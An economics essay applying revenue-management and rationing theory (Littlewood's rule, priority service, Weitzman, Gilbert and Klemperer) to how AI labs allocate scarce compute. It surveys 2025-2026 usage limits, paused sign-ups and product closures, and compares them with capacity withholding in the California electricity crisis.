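The lab loses almost nothing if it keeps 40 hours instead of 42.5, but it loses a lot if it keeps far more or far fewer. Even at the best level, an average of 5.4 hours go unsold. A lab can therefore have idle chips while it turns paying customers away, so idle chips don't prove that the shortage is false.

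When there are more than two prices, airlines can get an approximate answer by applying the rule to each pair of prices and adding up the results. Suppose some customers would pay only $2, and demand at $4 averages 30 hours with a standard deviation of 10. The lab would reserve about 48 hours for the $10 customers and 30 for the $4 customers, leaving about 22 of its 100 hours to sell at $2.

Littlewood's rule matters only when the seller can't take back what it has sold. If a lab's contracts let it interrupt a low-paying request when a higher-paying one arrives, it doesn't need to hold any chips back. But it can't easily break a one-year contract or halve the allowance of someone who has already paid for a month. A public release is a similar commitment, because people start to depend on the model and object if the lab withdraws it or slows it down. The rule therefore predicts that a lab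 expecting an uncertain number of high-paying customers will start with a restricted release and widen access once it knows how many there are. The more those customers offer compared with everyone else, the more chips the lab will hold back.

### Letting customers choose their place in the queue

California's rolling blackouts spared hospitals and a few other users and cut off everyone else in turn, regardless of how much they needed the power. Under priority service, customers instead choose in advance how reliable a supply they want and pay accordingly. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) showed how to set prices so that customers who value reliable power more choose more reliable service. Each customer should pay what the same service would cost on average in a market where the price changed continuously with supply.

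Suppose a lab has 100 customers who each want one GPU-hour a day. Half of them value it at $10 and half at $4. The lab has 100 hours available on half of all days and only 60 on the rest, when a surge in demand elsewhere takes the other 40. If it charges the running cost of $0.50 and picks customers at random on the short days, each customer has an 80 percent chance of service on average, and the service is worth an average of $560 a day to all customers combined.

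Now the lab offers a premium plan with guaranteed service and a basic plan that gets whatever is left. The market price would be $0.50 on a good day and $4 on a bad day, because on a bad day the 50 premium customers would take their hours and the basic customers would compete for the remaining ten. At these prices, a premium customer would pay an average of $2.25 a day. A basic customer, who gets service on every good day but only one bad day in five, would pay an average of $0.65.

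| | Values an hour at $10 | Values an hour at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of service with random choice | 80% | 80% |
| Average gain with random choice | $7.60 | $2.80 |
| Chance of service with two plans | 100% | 60% |
| Daily fee with two plans | $2.25 | $0.65 |
| Average gain with two plans | $7.75 | $1.75 |
| The same, if the lab refunds its profit equally | $8.80 | $2.80 |

The customers choose the plans meant for them. A basic customer would pay $1.60 more to upgrade, which is all the improvement is worth to them, while a premium customer who downgraded would save $1.60 but lose service worth $4. The total value of the service rises from $560 to $620. If the lab returns its $105 profit in equal shares, nobody is worse off than under random choice, which is Chao and Wilson's general result. But a lab would probably keep the $105, leaving basic customers worse off than under random choice.

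Chao and Wilson also found that several classes are enough to get most of the possible gain, and that customers' choices reveal what additional capacity would be worth. McAfee calculates in *Coarse Matching* that two equal classes capture 75 percent of the gain from a perfect ranking when customers' values and the chances of service are both spread evenly between zero and one. In that case, the loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of classes, so three classes would capture 89 percent and four 94 percent. If both distributions are bell-shaped, two classes capture about 63 percent. McAfee proves that two classes capture at least half the gain if neither distribution has too long a tail.

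That condition may not hold for AI. If most requests are worth a few cents and a handful are worth thousands of dollars, a premium class that includes the top half of customers puts the few with very valuable requests in with many ordinary users. In McAfee's long-tailed examples, the share that two classes capture can fall towards zero. A lab with such customers needs more classes, or a small top class with a very high price.

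Wilson's *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (1989) adds that priority contracts achieve most of the gains of a constantly changing price if customers' preferences are stable. Such a contract would suit a company that uses AI for the same task every day, but a programmer who needs urgent answers only before a deadline would do better to pay for priority on the day.

Priority service weakens the case for withholding a model because chips are scarce. The lab can let anyone use the model at the lowest priority, where they get only the chip time that nobody else wants. Some people will wait a long time, but excluding them saves the lab very little. A lab that gives a new model to only a few dozen customers is probably concerned about something besides chip time, such as danger, copying, the cost of hosting the model or the embarrassment of a slow service.

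### Why a lab might keep its price too low on purpose

The rules so far use prices to decide who gets service. In the spring of 2026, though, labs seemed to prefer usage limits to higher prices. One explanation is that customers have to spend money before they can benefit from a model. For example, a company building a product on a model has to write and test software and train its staff. *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) shows that a seller with such customers may earn more by committing to prices that leave some demand unmet than by raising the price until demand matches capacity.

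Suppose a lab has 20 GPU-hours a day. Ten large customers each need an hour every day and value it at $8. Twenty small customers value an hour at $6. Ten of them need one on a normal day, and all twenty do on a busy day. Half of all days are busy. Preparing to use the model costs each customer the equivalent of $0.50 a day.

If the lab lets the price clear the market, it charges $6 on busy days, when 30 customers compete for 20 hours. The small customers gain nothing at that price, so they must recover their preparation costs on normal days. Each needs the model on a normal day only one day in four, so it must gain $2 each time. The lab can therefore charge at most $4 on normal days, and its revenue averages $100 a day.

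Suppose the lab instead promises a price of $5.14 every day and picks customers at random when it can't serve them all. A small customer now gets service on 58 percent of days and gains $0.86 each time, which just covers the $0.50. The lab earns about $103 a day. It does better because a price cut on a normal day gives half its benefit to the large customers, who would have prepared anyway. On a busy day, two-thirds of the customers it serves are small, so more of the benefit goes to customers who were hesitating to prepare. This is wasteful, because on busy days the lab turns away a third of the large customers while it serves small ones who value the hour less.

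The extra 3 percent is small, and the result depends on small customers being worth attracting. But the argument supports the opposite of Littlewood's rule. A lab that wants thousands of developers to build on its next model has a reason to release it widely at a steady price with usage limits, even if a few rich customers would pay more for all of its chips today. Fewer developers will prepare for the next model if they expect the lab to reserve each new one for the highest bidders.

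*The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure*, a 1991 economics paper, finds that firms in several other industries turn away new customers and give established ones quotas when supply is tight. The paper treats this rationing as an efficient response to scarcity, and a lab that knows its regular customers well could have similar reasons to put them first.

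### Whether prices or rations reach the people who need a model most

A lab or a government may want scarce chip time to go to whoever needs it most, which isn't always whoever pays most. A hospital's security team may have a smaller budget than an advertising company but a greater need for a model that finds software flaws. In the 1977 paper *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, Weitzman compared prices with equal rations for everyone as ways to distribute goods such as food, shelter and medical care.

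Weitzman defines the ideal allocation as what people would buy if they all had the same income. He measures how far each system falls short by squaring the gap between what each person gets and the ideal, then averaging the squares. Equal rations fall short because needs differ, and prices fall short because incomes differ. The result is a simple formula:

advantage of prices = variance in demand due to need − variance in demand due to income

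Suppose four companies demand an average of 10 GPU-hours each. A company's need raises or lowers its demand by 3 hours, and its wealth raises or lowers it by another 4.

| Company | Ideal | With a market price | With equal rations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Rich, low need | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Poor, high need | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Poor, low need | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The average squared gap is 16 with a market price and 9 with equal rations, so rations do better. If need moved demand by 5 hours instead of 3, the average would still be 16 with a price but would rise to 25 with rations, so the price would do better.

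A worse shortage strengthens the case for rationing. Weitzman notes that differences in income matter more when the market price is higher, and in his formula their effect grows with the square of the price. If the price rises by half and everything else stays the same, the income term more than doubles. A lab that wants its model to reach people with small budgets therefore has more reason to set usage limits during a severe shortage.

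The strongest opposing evidence comes from Bulow and Klemperer (2012). *Regulated Prices, Rent-Seeking, and Consumer Surplus* shows that holding a price down can hurt customers as a group, even though each unit costs less, because some goods go to people who value them less. In a market that would otherwise be competitive, this always happens for some common shapes of demand, even if supply is fixed. For example, ten customers might want one GPU-hour, which one of them values at $100 and the others at $2. At a market price of $2, the first customer buys it and gains $98. If the lab gives it away by lottery, the expected gain is only $11.80. People may also waste effort trying to get around the limits, for example by opening several accounts.

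The two papers disagree partly because Bulow and Klemperer count what people would pay, which depends on their wealth, while Weitzman tries to remove the effect of wealth. For an ordinary commercial model, a few uses are probably worth so much more than the rest that prices or priority plans work better. Rations make more sense for a model that many underfunded organisations need for the same purpose, such as fixing flaws in their software before attackers find them.

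### How an AI model differs from an airline seat

*L'intérêt général et l'investissement* describes how engineer-economists at EDF, the state electricity monopoly where Boiteux worked, developed their pricing in 1948 and 1949 to reorganise the nation's power stations in line with their idea of the general interest. A private lab has no duty to serve the general interest, and it may even hold back supply to raise its prices. Its product also differs from electricity and airline seats in ways that change the pricing formulas.

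Littlewood's rule treats a seat that the airline holds back and fails to sell as worthless, but a lab can use an unsold GPU-hour at short notice for research that helps build its next model. If that research is worth $3 an hour in the earlier example, the lab should hold hours back until the chance of selling the last one at $10 falls to (4 − 3) ÷ (10 − 3), or 14 percent. That means keeping about 51 hours instead of 42.5. If the research is worth more than $4 an hour, the lab shouldn't sell any hours at $4. Flexible research therefore makes a restricted release more attractive, because the chips held back never have to sit idle.

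A lab can also learn from customers' requests to improve its next model. If what it learns from the $4 customers is worth another $2 an hour, and it learns nothing from the $10 customers, it should reserve only about 37.5 hours for the $10 customers, which favours a wider release.

A rival that buys access to a model can copy much of its ability through distillation, a risk airlines don't face when they sell tickets. To work out what a sale is worth, the lab has to subtract the expected loss from helping a rival, and the customer who offers the most may be the one it least wants to serve. The lab bears this loss itself, so it has a strong incentive to look for distillation.

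A lab bears only part of the harm its models do to outsiders. This is the most serious gap in the analogy, because the pricing rules rest on the assumption that the highest bidder will put scarce capacity to the best use. A passenger who pays $1,000 for a seat rarely does more damage to strangers than one who pays $200. But willingness to pay for a dangerous model doesn't measure its benefit to society or its risk.

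### Adding harm to the formulas

Boiteux wanted prices to show customers what their choices cost the community, and he later argued for a carbon tax, according to Rochet. The same principle applies to a model that can harm outsiders. The social value of each use is its value to the customer, minus the expected harm to everyone else, plus any benefit to them.

Suppose each hour that the lab sells to a high payer causes some expected harm, while the $4 customers cause none. Littlewood's ratio becomes 4 ÷ (10 − harm):

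| Expected harm per high-payer hour | Hours to keep for high payers |
|---|---|
| $0 | 42.5 |
| $2 | 40 |
| $5 | 32 |
| $6 or more | 0 |

Once the harm reaches $6 an hour, a high payer's hour is worth no more to society than a $4 customer's, so there is no reason to hold chips back. But a lab that counts only 5 percent of the harm would hold back 42.3 hours when the harm is $5 an hour, almost the same as if there were no harm.

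A tax or a fine could make the lab account for the full harm, but a higher price per hour is a poor way to stop the worst misuse. Suppose one customer in a million will use the model to cause $1 billion of damage, an expected harm of $1,000 per customer. A $1,000 fee would drive away most harmless customers, who might have spent a few dollars each, while a criminal who hoped to make $1 million from an attack would pay it. Priority plans have the same weakness, because an attacker and a defender who both need a fast, reliable model will choose the same plan.

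A restricted release lets the lab choose customers by who they are and what they will do with the model, as California's grid did when it kept the hospitals running. A lab that first gives a dangerous model to the companies that maintain widely used software follows the same principle. Those companies may also be its richest customers, in which case Littlewood's rule and concern about harm would lead the lab to choose the same customers.

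## How AI labs ration access

In August 2025, OpenAI told its customers the order in which it would serve them. Labs rarely publish this. They usually ration scarce chip time through usage limits, prices, contracts and closed sign-ups, so outsiders can only infer who has priority from who loses access.

### OpenAI's published priorities

The list came a few days after the launch of GPT-5, which drew more demand than OpenAI could meet. Chief executive Sam Altman set out four steps, according to The Stack:

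1. Current paying ChatGPT users would get more total use than they had before the launch.
2. Customers of the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model and pays by the token, would get the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised them. That left room for API use to grow by about 30 percent.
3. Free ChatGPT users would get better service.
4. New API demand beyond that would come last.

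OpenAI put existing customers ahead of new ones, and its own app ahead of most growth in products that other companies build on its models. Even free users had priority over new business customers who were ready to pay. A lab trying to earn as much as possible that month would be unlikely to choose this order. It makes more sense if OpenAI expected many free users to subscribe later. Microsoft made a similar decision when it supplied its own products before Azure.

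Research uses the same chips but isn't on the list. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that OpenAI had been short of compute for years and that its most intense internal discussions were about how to divide it.

With GPT-5, ChatGPT also began using an automatic switcher by default to choose a model for each request. A switcher saves compute whenever it picks a smaller model, and the user may not notice. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman admitted that the switcher had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI promised to make clearer which model was answering, and it let Plus subscribers go back to the older GPT-4o.

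Subscribers had also complained that they could send fewer requests in total than before. OpenAI raised the weekly limit on GPT-5's slower "thinking" mode from 200 requests to 3,000, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman outlines ChatGPT fixes amid subscription cancellation warnings* (2025). A fifteenfold increase within days suggests that the first limit was much tighter than necessary, that OpenAI took chips from other work, or that few people would send close to 3,000 requests.

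### Limits by the hour and by the week

A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another request, so the lab needs a limit to hold usage down. In March 2026 Anthropic made its limits depend on the time of day. From 13 to 28 March, it first doubled most users' limits for each five-hour session outside weekday peak hours (8 am to 2 pm in New York), according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

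Before the offer ended, Anthropic also made session allowances run out faster during peak hours. It explained the change through a staff member's posts on X after days of complaints, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. About 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan lost the most, while the change affected only about 2 percent of subscribers to the $200 Max 20x plan. Neither measure applied to Enterprise plans.

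Weekly allowances stayed the same, so people who could wait until the evening lost little. The peak hours cover the American morning and the European afternoon, but in Beijing they fall between 8 pm and 2 am. The change therefore most affected office workers in America and Europe on cheap plans. Some heavy users rearranged their working days around the peak hours, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. This resembles peak-load pricing, except that peak use consumes more of a customer's allowance instead of costing more money. Anthropic also schedules its own training around the peak, according to a source cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

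Other labs set simpler limits. Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025, and in the spring of 2026 OpenAI limited Plus subscribers' daily use to prevent very long sessions.

Anthropic later varied its weekly limits too, giving subscribers 50 percent more use of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 13 May 2026 (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). The company repeatedly extended the offer. On 29 August it announced that it would permanently raise the standard limit by 25 percent from 14 September, and added that this was a 17 percent reduction from the current level. If the standard limit was 100, the temporary one was 150 and the new one 125. Reece (2026), who quotes the announcement, had to read it several times before concluding that it was bad news.

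paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, argues that a promotion which lasts four months, with four different end dates, has become the product. Temporary offers do have an advantage for a lab that doesn't know how many chips it will have to spare. It can let an offer lapse when chips run short, without breaking a promise or changing a price.

### Charging by use and blocking outside tools

Flat fees become expensive for a lab when customers run agents all day. Parekh cites SemiAnalysis tests in which a $200 Anthropic plan covered about $2,485 of work at API prices before reaching its cap on the top-tier model, Fable 5.1. A $200 OpenAI plan covered about $2,897 of work by GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship. A customer who uses the whole allowance therefore pays about a twelfth of the API price at Anthropic and about a fourteenth at OpenAI.

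SemiAnalysis roughly estimates that subscriptions bring in 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40 percent of its inference compute. On those figures, Anthropic earns at least six times as much per hour of chip time from its other customers as from subscribers. It would not necessarily earn six times as much by shifting chip time from subscribers to those customers, though, because customers who pay by the token may already be getting all they want at the current price.

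Anthropic has moved some of the heaviest use from flat fees to per-token pricing. In April 2026 it stopped letting heavy users run other companies' agents on its flat-rate plans. In mid-2026 it launched Fable 5 at double the price of its Opus model, and subscription plans covered it for only two weeks, after which subscribers had to pay per token.

Such rules help light users, because a few people running agents around the clock no longer crowd them out. Makers of outside tools are worse off, since their customers now have to pay the API price while Claude Code still comes with the subscription. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its own tool as well as conserve computing capacity. It raised Claude Code limits by 50 percent only a month later, which is consistent with favouring its own product, though newly arrived chips could also explain the increase.

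### Suspended sign-ups

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and stopped taking new subscribers within days. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that 48 hours of demand had pushed the company close to its capacity limits. Existing subscribers kept their service, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. American export controls make it harder for Chinese labs to buy advanced chips, so Moonshot could not easily rent more computing capacity.

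OpenAI did much the same in September. On the 10th, a week after launching Astra, it paused sales of its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as the Plus plan. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the product, said the $200 plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems and that pausing it was "the smallest step" that preserved broad access (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Existing subscribers kept their plans. OpenAI also kept selling the $100 Pro plan, the cheaper plans, API access and enterprise accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*).

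Turning away new customers for the $200 plan made commercial sense for OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis, that plan gave about four times as much Astra usage per dollar as the $20 Plus plan, so those customers would have paid the most per month but the least for each hour of chip time.

鲍 reports in *需求过大，OpenAI宣布暂停200美元Pro 20X新增订阅，已订用户不受影响* that Sottiaux, who had earlier assured users that the company had enough compute, conceded that he should not have underestimated Astra. Agents make demand hard to predict, according to the article, because total use is the number of agents times the tasks each one does times the tokens per task, and a better model can raise all three. If there are 20 percent more agents, each doing twice as many tasks with two-thirds more tokens per task, total use quadruples.

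OpenAI had already suspended new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023, after its first developer conference brought a rush of users. Its compute then grew nearly tenfold, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, but it still ran short in 2026. More capacity doesn't end rationing if each new model gives people more reasons to use it.

### The subscription changes of autumn 2026

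OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro plan returned on 29 September with half its former allowance for ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for office tasks and programming. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI also introduced a $500 plan. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the smaller allowance to more efficient models. Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance until 29 October. The $500 plan was the only Pro plan that included Ultrafast, the fastest way to use Astra, and subscribers to the other two could not unlock it by buying extra credits.

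On 29 October, the day the old allowances were due to end, OpenAI gave in to complaints and announced that it was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Sottiaux said usage would "stay the same" for existing $200 subscribers, which implies that OpenAI had doubled the reduced allowance, restoring the old one.

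OpenAI doesn't publish numerical allowances, but SemiAnalysis' comparisons show roughly how the price of usage changed. The table shows what the old $200 plan's monthly Astra allowance would cost at each plan's rate, assuming the October increase doubled the September allowances.

| Plan | Before 29 September | New subscribers from 29 September | From 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $400 | $200 |
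| $200 | $200 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | Not on sale | $413 | $207 |

Monthly prices stayed the same on every plan, but the cost of using Astra on the $200 plan doubled for new subscribers and then returned to its old level. Existing $200 subscribers kept the old rate throughout and gained nothing from the doubling. Subscribers on the $100 and $500 plans gained the most.

Anthropic relaxed its limits at almost the same time. By 30 October it had removed the five-hour limit for most subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Newer accounts could still face the limit, and weekly allowances did not change. Subscribers without the limit could now do a week's work in a few long sessions, including at busy times.

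### Rationing large customers and closing products

A large customer can protect itself with a contract that reserves capacity. OpenAI put its existing API commitments second on its 2025 list, well ahead of new API demand. But even large customers can face limits. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google could not give Meta as much Gemini capacity as it wanted and had limited its use. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the shortage affected several of Google's clients, Meta particularly.

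Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. After Google capped Meta's use of Gemini, Meta told staff to use tokens more efficiently. It was already moving work to its own newer model, Muse Spark, an alternative that most customers lack. Google was renting computing power from SpaceX at the time, so the shortage was probably real. Google may also have been reluctant to give scarce chips to a rival in advertising and AI when its own products needed them, but neither company would comment.

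Labs can free the most chips at once by closing a product. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, its video generator. Sora was using a lot of compute while the company prioritized enterprise products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Claw Times reports that finance chief Sarah Friar told the Associated Press that OpenAI had to make sure its upcoming model had enough compute.

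Sora had peaked at about a million active users and had fewer than 500,000 by the time of the announcement. Its compute cost is most often estimated at $1 million a day, though some estimates are as high as $15 million. Even the lower figure is at least $2 a day per remaining user, or about $60 a month, three times the price of a Plus subscription.

Sora's app users lost access on 26 April, but developers could use the API until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. This gave consumers one month's notice and companies that had built software on Sora six months to replace it. Disney, which had a Sora partnership worth up to $1 billion, reportedly learned of the closure an hour before the public. OpenAI continued part of the research by keeping the Sora research team working on simulations for robotics.

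### Why labs leave queues instead of raising prices

Many of these limits are effectively price rises. A customer who pays the same $200 for half the usage pays twice as much per token. Labs have also raised prices openly, as with Fable 5. During OpenAI's September pause, customers who couldn't get the $200 plan could still buy Astra through the API, but those who would have used the plan's whole allowance had to pay up to 14 times as much for the same usage. It is puzzling that labs keep pricing flat-rate plans so low that they have to limit them and sometimes stop selling them.

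Customers respond to prices. Friar said that a price cut for Luna, one of OpenAI's models, increased its use tenfold over the summer of 2026. Some of that use probably came from people switching from other models, but the increase suggests that raising prices would reduce demand substantially.

Forecasting mistakes explain some of the queues. Labs set prices before they know how popular a model will be, and pausing sales is easier to undo than raising prices. OpenAI resumed sales of its $200 plan after 19 days, and Moonshot planned to reopen as soon as it could. Anthropic's limits have lasted much longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too many chips. That preference explains why Anthropic runs short of compute, but not why it rations by time of day instead of charging more.

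A lab may also limit usage instead of raising prices because it fears angering customers. But OpenAI's $200 subscribers objected so strongly to a smaller allowance at the same price that the company backed down, which suggests that customers see such a cut as a price rise. Limits probably help a lab avoid complaints mainly when it doesn't publish them and changes them only slightly.

Cheap plans may also persuade customers to invest in using a product, as in Gilbert and Klemperer's model of rationing. SemiAnalysis likewise regards subscriptions as a form of marketing. Labs have been generous with their programming tools, whose users build habits and software around a particular model. But new API customers also have to invest before they benefit, and OpenAI gave them the lowest priority in August 2025. It may have thought that taking on developers it couldn't serve reliably would do more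 harm than making them wait.

Rivalry between labs explains more of the timing of changes to usage limits. When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own. According to Parekh, OpenAI's habit of resetting users' allowances early helped Codex win customers and forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts more than once. Both companies then relaxed limits in late October. A lab that raises prices or tightens limits alone risks losing customers to a competitor with more chips, and it may not get them back when its shortage ends. Both labs were also preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to keep adding customers, although investors will also look at revenue per chip.

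Competition for customers and bad forecasts explain most of the cases involving subscribers, but not Google's treatment of Meta. A company as rich as Meta would presumably have paid more, so either an existing contract fixed the price or Google had a more valuable use for the chips.

### What rationing means for a new model

In the earlier examples, the premium model earned $6 for each hour of chip time. If subscribers use it under a flat-fee plan they already pay for, the lab earns nothing extra in the short run. If all the lab's chips are in use and could otherwise earn $4 an hour, giving those subscribers 30 more hours of chip time would cost the lab $120. The release would be profitable only if it attracted enough new subscribers or kept enough existing ones from leaving.

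A lab short of compute can still release a model if it stops subscribers from using more chip time than before. OpenAI warned that Astra could use up subscribers' allowances faster than its predecessor, which would let them do less before reaching the limit. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscription plans for two weeks before customers had to pay for it by the token. Both models were available to the public, but most people could afford only limited use.

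Astra was hard to get even at launch. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026) noted on 3 September that people couldn't use it yet. Only a handful of enterprise customers had access, which gave OpenAI time to expand its capacity, according to Osmonbekov. Altman apologised for the "messy" rollout and reset the usage limits of the other paying customers to compensate them for the wait, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Ordinary subscribers got the model within days, but demand then forced the pause on the $200 plan. An announcement date can therefore be a poor guide to when a model starts to affect the world.

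A shortage of chips can cause delays like these without any judgement about safety. OpenAI closed Sora and stopped selling the $200 plan because it was short of chips. But chip shortages and safety concerns can also affect the same model within weeks. OpenAI paused Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The first customers in September were users of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, so the phased launch may have addressed both the shortage and the safety concern.

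A lab that is short of chips has reason to limit its heaviest users, keep serving existing customers and reopen sign-ups as capacity arrives. These measures don't stop an attacker who needs little chip time. OpenAI's September pause kept out new subscribers who wanted to run Astra all day, but anyone could still sign up for the $20 plan and ask Astra a few questions.

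## Commercial reasons to hold back a model

Labs ration scarce chips through usage limits and closed sign-ups. But a lab may also restrict a harmless model it could easily serve, because wide access would lower its prices, give rivals something to copy or help companies that compete with its own products. A chip shortage strengthens some of these motives and weakens others.

### Raising prices by holding back supply

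A company with several power stations can sometimes earn more by switching some of them off. It loses the profit those stations would have made, but it comes out ahead if the others' electricity sells at a high enough price to more than make up for the loss. *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) gives the example of a company that owns 3,000 megawatts of capacity and idles half of it for an hour. The price starts at $60 per megawatt-hour, and the company's costs are about $55.

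| | Price rises by $36 | Price rises by $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost on the idle half | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| Extra revenue on the other half | $54,000 | $4,500 |
| Costs saved | $78,750 | $82,500 |
| Change in profit | $42,750 | −$3,000 |

The price rises more when demand is high and only the most expensive plants are left to replace the missing power. The company can raise the price this way without an agreement with its rivals.

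A lab could try the same with chips. If it sells 100 GPU-hours at $4 each, and each costs $0.50 to run, it makes $350. If it leaves 20 hours idle, it makes more only if the price rises above about $4.88, a 22 percent increase. For a lab that owns a fifth of the industry's chips, idling a fifth of them removes 4 percent of the total supply. That would raise prices by 22 percent only if customers barely cut their purchases as prices rose.

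Electricity customers in California hardly responded to price changes, because most of them paid fixed rates and never saw the hourly price. AI customers seem to respond much more, judging by the jump in use after OpenAI cut Luna's price. This makes idling chips less attractive for a lab than idling a plant was for a power company.

### The California electricity crisis

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. The state's big utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five outside companies and bought power for their customers in daily and hourly auctions. In the summer of 2000, wholesale prices were nearly 500 percent higher than in the same months of the two previous years. Fuel costs and demand had risen, and less power was arriving from other states, so economists had to work out how much of the price increase came from real scarcity.

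In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) estimated what the wholesale electricity price would have been if no company could influence it. For each hour, they ranked the gas-fired plants by running cost, including fuel and pollution permits. They simulated random breakdowns 100 times and averaged the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand. In June 2000, this competitive price averaged $54 per megawatt-hour, while the actual price averaged $120.

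Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. Borenstein and colleagues attributed 21 percent of the increase to higher production costs and 20 percent to profits that the cheaper plants would have made even in a competitive market. They attributed the other 59 percent to market power, though this share also includes any effect of bad judgement and confusion in a new market.

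Market power depended heavily on scarcity. Between December and April, when demand was low, prices were within about 2 percent of the competitive level. The gap widened as rival plants reached capacity and could no longer replace the output a company held back. For a given level of demand on their plants, the companies behaved much the same in 2000 as in the two years before. But imports in late summer had fallen by almost half since 1999, so buyers had to rely on those plants in far more hours.

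Joskow and Kahn looked for the missing output directly, in 96 hours of June 2000 when the price was high enough for nearly every gas-fired plant to make money. In southern California, four companies' plants could have produced 11,308 megawatts but produced only 7,394. Reserves that the grid operator had set aside and not used could explain at most 1,326 megawatts of the difference, leaving almost 2,600 unexplained. For breakdowns to be the cause, 15 to 24 percent of capacity would have had to be out of order in that summer's high-priced hours, compared with a normal rate of about 7.5 percent.

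The test is most persuasive when it compares companies. Duke Energy had apparently sold about 90 percent of its potential output in advance, so it gained little from a higher price. Its southern plants produced 675 of a possible 717 megawatts in those 96 hours, while the other three companies each left more than 1,200 megawatts unused.

### The generators' defence

William Hogan and Scott Harvey, the main critics of this research, argued that engineering problems, start-up costs and uncertainty about demand could produce the same pattern. Operators have to decide hours ahead whether to start a plant, and a plant left idle because of a wrong forecast looks the same as one withheld on purpose. Joskow and Kahn (2001), in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, replied that if forecasting were so hard, many plants would have run at a loss by mistake. They found one such case among 660. But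 they conceded that "all of the outages may have been forced" and that they could not prove a company had held back any particular plant to raise prices.

The comparison with Duke was also criticized. Hogan and Harvey (2001), in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California*, pointed out that AES had sold more in advance than any other company and still had unusually many breakdowns. Joskow and Kahn answered that AES had in effect rented its plants to Williams, which chose how much to produce and profited when prices rose. If that is right, AES is not a counterexample. However, Joskow and Kahn's research was commissioned by Southern California Edison, a utility with an interest in the findings because it had to buy power at these prices.

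The state's utility regulator, the CPUC, went further than the economists and found that on all but two of 32 days with statewide blackouts or service interruptions, the five biggest generators failed to supply well over 500 megawatts that they could have produced. Mirant, one of the five, complained that the regulator had promised to explain when and why plants were down but left this out, according to EC&M's *California energy companies respond to accusations they withheld power*. Former workers separately accused Duke of cutting output in January 2001 to raise prices. Duke released its operating logs in reply, according to News On 6's *DUKE ENERGY releases California energy records to counter accusations of price gouging* (2001).

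The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published a critique of the benchmark itself. Nobody would build a power station if prices never rose above running costs, so a high price alone doesn't show market power. Boiteux's peak-load pricing supports this, but it can't explain why so much capacity stood idle while prices were high.

Federal investigators agreed with the economists about one kind of withholding. In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded that companies had affected prices by inflating their bids and by offering power at prices too high to sell. The staff left the physical shutdown of plants to a separate inquiry. They also concluded that nobody could have successfully manipulated a properly working market, and they blamed the market's problems on badly designed rules and an imbalance between supply and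 demand.

### Why a lab with busy chips is a different case

A lab that withholds a model can still use its chips to serve an older model or do research, whereas an idle power station produces nothing. If all its chips are busy, the lab hasn't reduced the supply of computing, though customers may be unhappy about missing the better model.

When a lab moves chips from serving customers to research, it reduces supply to customers, which may raise prices. But a lab with no influence over prices would do the same whenever research was worth more to it than customers would pay. The move suggests market power only if the lab uses the chips for work it values less than the sales it gave up.

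Even a monopolist that wants to limit output has no reason to withhold a more efficient model, because it can use that model to produce the same output with less compute. In the earlier example, a lab with 100 busy GPU-hours could complete 200 tasks with its faster model and only 100 with the old one. If selling 200 tasks would push the price from $4 down to $1.80, revenue would fall from $400 to $360. Withholding the faster model would avoid that loss, but the lab would gain more by using it to complete 100 tasks in 50 hours and giving the other 50 hours to research.

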